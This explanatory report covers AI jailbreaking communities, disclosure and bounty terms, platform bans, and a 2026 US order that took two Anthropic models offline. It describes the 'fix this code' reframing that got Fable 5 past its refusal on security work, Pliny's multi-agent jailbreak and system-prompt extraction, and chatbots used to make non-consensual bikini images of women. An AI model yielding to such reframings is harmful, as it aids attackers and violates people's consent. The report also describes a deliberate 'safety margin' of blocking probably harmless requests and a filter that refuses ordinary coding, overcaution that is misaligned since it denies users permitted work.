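People who report jailbreaks still complain of getting no reply. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company wasn't answering a security researcher's emails about a jailbreak that still worked. In July, he and colleagues from CERT, a long-established centre that handles reports of software flaws, had described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. This is his account, and his findings may have fallen outside the one programme that Anthropic had opened to everybody. But an anonymous hobbyist has little reason to expect a reply if a researcher working with CERT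 can't get one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies sometimes ignore reports for fear of being sued, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence of this, and understaffing would explain the lack of response just as well.

### The price of a bounty

The bounties require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them from discussing what they find. Some secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but Anthropic's terms also forbid discussing fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's cover all prompts and findings. It is also unclear whether someone who has signed with one company may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

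Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such a contract for "the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them". Many Hacker News commenters also objected when OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. They said it silenced participants, gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission and left everyone else with no responsible way to report. One wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing was a lot to ask. These commenters are not a sample of jailbreakers, and it is impossible to tell how many capable people stayed away.

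Jailbreakers who care about recognition lose more than others by signing a secrecy agreement, because they then have no dated post to point to. The company also judges how serious the jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria, and it would rather announce that its model withstood testing than that it failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to publish on X instead. Anthropic has warned that someone without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

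Reporting a jailbreak also raises a legal worry, because it means admitting to having probed a model for harmful answers, which breaks the developer's usage policies. Companies often promise not to take legal action against researchers who report ordinary security flaws, but these promises may not cover jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period, while keeping the full prompt and the harmful answers secret. They also want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company and credit the finder afterwards. It would be modelled on CERT's coordination centre, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT's process, though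 it depends on companies being willing to respond.

The clearing house would suit professional researchers better than most members of jailbreaking communities. It would check the identity of everyone who submitted a report, which could put off people known only by a pseudonym. Public credit would not motivate a member who just wants the prompt to keep working.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026, Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak and would hold it back for a disclosure period. He cited the political climate and his fear of "more model bans", apparently referring to the US order that had taken Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline the month before. Less than a year earlier, he had gone public with his gpt-oss jailbreak almost immediately.

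His stated reason for keeping the prompt secret was his fear that people would lose access to models, not that criminals might use it. This is compatible with his belief that information should usually be free, because keeping one prompt secret could protect people's freedom to explore models, which they would lose if the government had the models switched off.

Silence on X probably would not prevent another ban, though. Techdirt had reported that the tip-off behind the June order came from Amazon, so a jailbreak can alarm officials without going viral. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want governments to hear about more jailbreaks, and their clearing house would notify the relevant agencies at the same time as the companies. Anyone who shares Pliny's fear would have good reason not to use it. An agreed severity scale might reassure such people if it convinced officials that most jailbreaks don't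 justify a shutdown. Anthropic hopes its scale will help developers and governments discuss the risks in consistent terms.

By withholding the prompt, Pliny also left the public relying on safeguards that he believed he could defeat, and he usually accuses the companies of encouraging that false confidence. The public couldn't test his claim and had to judge it by his record. Developers could have tested it if Pliny sent them the prompt, but it is unclear which companies he told, whether they fixed the weakness, and whether he has since published the jailbreak.

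## What happens when platforms and AI companies act against them?

Platforms and AI companies can close forums, ban accounts and block working prompts. Jailbreakers have mostly responded by moving or by sharing less openly, and there is little sign that many have stopped. Reddit closed their largest public forum in December 2025, and displaced members were filling Discord servers within hours. In June 2026 the US government went much further by restricting two models after Amazon reported a jailbreak, so everyone lost access, including people who had never tried a jailbreak.

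### The closing of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

On 18 December 2025, visitors to r/ChatGPTJailbreak found a notice that Reddit had banned the subreddit for violating Rule 8. According to PiunikaWeb, an X user named Max Quillren wrote that the community had received no warning. The decision came from the company, since Reddit's administrators, rather than volunteer moderators, enforce sitewide rules.

Rule 8 forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. It is an odd rule to cite, because a jailbreak posted there normally affects a chatbot on another company's computers rather than Reddit itself. Reddit does not seem to have explained its reasoning beyond the notice.

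Some guessed that Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak to protect its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. Reddit might well prefer not to host the biggest forum for defeating OpenAI's safeguards. But it announced the OpenAI deal in May 2024 and tolerated the forum for another year and a half, so the deal alone does not explain the timing. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a critical blog post, interprets the ban as a deliberate message that open discussion of jailbreaking is no longer acceptable, but offers no inside knowledge of the decision. Its prediction that the ban would push people's experiments out of sight is more convincing, because Discord servers are harder for outsiders to search than a subreddit.

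Nobody seems to have counted how many members moved to Discord or to decentralised platforms, or how many simply stopped.

### Altered photos of women

Five days after the ban, news spread of a WIRED investigation into people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes one of WIRED's examples, a Reddit thread called "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy", where users exchanged prompts and techniques. The thread had disappeared by the time the story came out. A newsletter item, *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Shopifreaks, 2025), connects the practice with r/ChatGPTJailbreak and mentions that Reddit had banned the forum.

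There is little evidence that Reddit banned the forum because of these pictures. The ban came before WIRED published its story, so the published story cannot have caused it, although WIRED's reporters may have contacted Reddit while they were working on it. Reddit also did not cite its separate rule against posting intimate images of people without their consent, which would have been the natural one to cite for the pictures. But companies sometimes cite a broad rule when a narrower one would fit, so the pictures could still have contributed to the ban.

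Whatever Reddit's reason, the thread shows that the forum's critics had a valid objection. The women had no say in how their photos were used, and arguments about what adults may read in private don't apply to their case.

### X, GitHub and Discord

X's new terms of service took effect on 15 January 2026, four weeks after the Reddit ban. Pliny the Liberator was among the first to notice that the new terms mentioned jailbreaking. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, misuse under the terms covers attempts to get around the platform's controls, "including through 'jailbreaking', 'prompt engineering, or injection'". The comparable list in X's 2024 terms did not include that phrase. X can close the accounts of people who break the rule.

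As worded, the rule seems to protect X's own systems, above all the chatbot Grok, rather than ban all talk about jailbreaks. Someone who posts a jailbreak for ChatGPT has not obviously tried to bypass any control on X, and Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks of other companies' models there in June 2026. The rule could deter people from attacking Grok. So could another change in the same terms, which treats prompts and answers as content that X may use to train its models, because anyone who tests a new jailbreak on Grok gives X a copy of it.

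PiunikaWeb described the start of a coordinated effort by the big platforms and said GitHub was removing repositories. It named none of the repositories, and there seems to be no other report of such removals. X was also rewriting its terms for an unrelated reason, a start-up's attempt to take over the Twitter trademark. Two companies changing their policies in the same month is weak evidence that they were working together.

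Discord does not appear to have taken similar action. The servers run by Pliny's circle and by David McCarthy were still operating in 2026, each with thousands of members. Discord now matters more to jailbreakers than it did before the Reddit ban, so a similar ban there would probably do more damage.

### What earlier Reddit bans did

Researchers have studied what happened after several earlier bans, mostly of hateful or extremist forums. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined Reddit's 2015 bans of r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. They listed hateful words typical of the two forums and compared the forums' users with similar people elsewhere on Reddit. More of the banned forums' users than expected stopped using Reddit altogether. Those who stayed used those words at least 80 per cent less, and the subreddits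 they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

That study could not follow people who left the site. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did so in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), which looked at a community of Donald Trump supporters and one of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both had set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active after the move and attracted fewer newcomers. But the Trump supporters showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on their new site, whereas the incels showed no clear change of this kind.

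How many people move also depends on the group. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Corrado Monti and colleagues (2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate with a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory. Many users of each went to Voat, a copy of Reddit with almost no moderation. The QAnon users were much more likely to leave Reddit entirely, and they tended to rebuild their old social connections on Voat.

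The finding about newcomers probably applies to jailbreakers. Someone annoyed by a single refusal could find r/ChatGPTJailbreak through a search engine, but may not bother looking for an invitation to a Discord server. Most people who try to get past a refusal seem to be casual users, so the ban may have reduced casual jailbreaking more than the work of committed jailbreak writers.

The other findings apply less well to jailbreak communities. Hateful posts are harmful in themselves, so removing a forum can remove some of the harm, but the harm from a jailbreak happens later, in a private conversation with a chatbot. A former member who stopped mentioning jailbreaking on Reddit would count as a success by the 2015 study's measures, even if he still used the same prompts every day.

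Jailbreakers also had less to rebuild. The two communities in the 2021 study had to create new websites, whereas BASI and several other Discord servers were already running when Reddit acted. Many members wanted only a prompt that worked, and a copy posted elsewhere served them equally well. A better comparison might be r/DarkNetMarkets, where people discussed buying drugs online. Its users had also come for practical information, and when Reddit banned it in March 2018, many followed that information to Dread, a similar forum on the dark web that was much harder to police.

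It is unclear what "more extreme" would mean for jailbreakers. It could mean spending more time among people who sell jailbreaks or use them for crime. This could happen on private servers, but nobody seems to have measured it. A researcher who tried would also have to account for casual members leaving. If they drop out and the enthusiasts move to Discord, the average member there will be more committed than the average member on Reddit was, even if no individual has changed.

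### How AI companies change the incentives

AI companies have more ways to respond than platforms do. They patch jailbreaks, suspend accounts, pay for reports, invite known jailbreakers to test their models, and occasionally hire them. Some of these measures punish people for sharing jailbreaks, and others reward them for telling only the company.

Patching mostly hurts members who share their prompts, which is why some keep theirs private. But private prompts can lose their value too, because they may not work on newer models. 0DIN (2026), a company that collects jailbreaks and sells tools for testing models against them, had 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Fable went offline before the company had finished testing.

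More cautious safeguards can also create new jailbreakers. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this leaves fewer gaps for dangerous ones. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many people will therefore get refusals that they rightly consider mistaken, and some will look for a way around them. Anthropic reduces the temptation by passing blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the user often still gets an answer.

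Suspending accounts puts the risk on whoever uses a jailbreak, including people who only copied it. How much this deters them depends on what they would lose. A hobbyist may be able to open another account in minutes, but Ayrin could have lost her AI boyfriend, and a programmer who relies on Claude for work could lose a lot of income. There seem to be no public figures on how many accounts companies close specifically for jailbreaking.

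Sharing a jailbreak only on a private Discord server hides it from employees browsing Reddit, but every test of it still leaves a record on the computers of the company whose model it attacks. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company still has to recognise the attack among an enormous number of ordinary conversations, which is easier if many people use the same wording.

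Bounties change incentives most for skilled members. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from an unreleased system. It invited participants from an earlier programme, so doing well in one programme could lead to an invitation to another. Someone who posts such a jailbreak on X gets attention but probably gives up the money.

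Most jailbreaks would not earn a bounty, however. A programme about weapons would not pay for a prompt that gets a chatbot to write erotica, so the prompt's author loses nothing by sharing it on a forum or only with friends. Bounties may therefore draw the most capable people and the most dangerous discoveries away from the communities without much changing the everyday exchange of prompts.

A public record helps members get invitations and jobs, so ambitious members have a reason to publish at first. Once they sign a contract, they usually have to stop. The same would apply to anyone hired by a developer, including Alex Albert. The communities then lose some of the people who used to explain how things worked.

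### June 2026: two models go offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Neither version was available to anyone on 12 June.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
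| 11 June | Amazon calls officials about a report by its researchers |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The order covered even foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

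Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal to look for security problems by telling it to "fix this code". An attacker could use the repairs to find the weaknesses. But according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, thought the company could not meaningfully fix this and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders.

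Anthropic at first described the findings as a small number of minor weaknesses that were already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Every other model the company tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so the code gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the detailed list Anthropic published in July includes writing exploits among the things Fable's filters are meant to block, so that one result looks like a failure of the safeguards, although probably not a dangerous one.

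### Who refused what?

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that senior White House officials called the restrictions a last resort.

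A source at Anthropic gave a different account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said a caller at 1 p.m. on 12 June gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, without providing further details. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic said openly that it thought the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall, and an official who thought it was serious could easily have taken that as a refusal.

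The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House also suspected a group linked to China of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any connection.

### Did Pliny cause it?

Soon after the release, Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents together to obtain useful information on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives, and he posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. 0DIN calls his post the immediate cause of the order. In the podcast episode *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks*, Wilson (2026) says more generally that the White House was responding to "a bunch of jailbreakers".

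The evidence suggests that Amazon, not Pliny, prompted the order. Axios traced the order to Amazon's call and reported that at least five other companies had contacted officials. Sacks attributed the discovery to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, a description he probably would not use for Pliny. Anthropic also named the Amazon report. Pliny's post may have made officials more nervous, but none of them seems to have said so.

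It is also uncertain whether Pliny's jailbreak worked. Anthropic told Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek that some of the answers in Pliny's examples did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Pliny may have missed that blocked requests are passed to Opus 4.8, and mistaken the older model's answers for Fable's. But Anthropic has an interest in minimising the problem, and outsiders can't check its records. The company does not consider revealing a system prompt a security problem, and publishes its system prompts itself.

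### How jailbreakers and security specialists reacted

The most organised protest came from professionals. About 100 security specialists, from companies including Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. They argued that other models could find the same flaws and that defenders needed the help. Moussouris suggested T-shirts reading "fix this code" on one side and "this shirt is a munition" on the other. The joke refers to shirts printed with forbidden code, which campaigners against export controls on encryption wore in the 1990s.

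AI Village, one of the groups that helped draft the letter, is close to the hobbyists. It has run two public events at the hacking conference DEF CON where people tried to break language models, and the US Defense Department took part in one of them. In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), AI Village accepted that determined attackers can defeat any model's safeguards, and argued that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance. It also pointed out that many of the independent programmers who depend on such models to keep their software secure are not US citizens.

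Much less is known about how ordinary members of jailbreaking communities reacted. The clearest sign that the order changed anybody's behaviour is Pliny's later decision to withhold a jailbreak for fear of "more model bans". The episode also put people like him in an awkward position, because the letter's case depended on the jailbreak being ordinary and nearly harmless, while jailbreakers who want attention have good reason to make their discoveries sound important. After June, an exaggerated claim could lead to other people losing access to a model.

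### After the order

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It admits that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The filter therefore slightly inconveniences users who have never attempted a jailbreak, because Fable sometimes declines to help them with ordinary code.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government when it learns of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to let officials test its new safeguards. A hobbyist who reports a serious jailbreak to the company can now expect officials to hear about it. Some will welcome that, but anyone who distrusts both the company and the government has another reason not to report what they find.

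The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration before release.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Jailbreakers can still attack the models already on sale, but they will have no new Anthropic frontier model to race to break until the pause ends.
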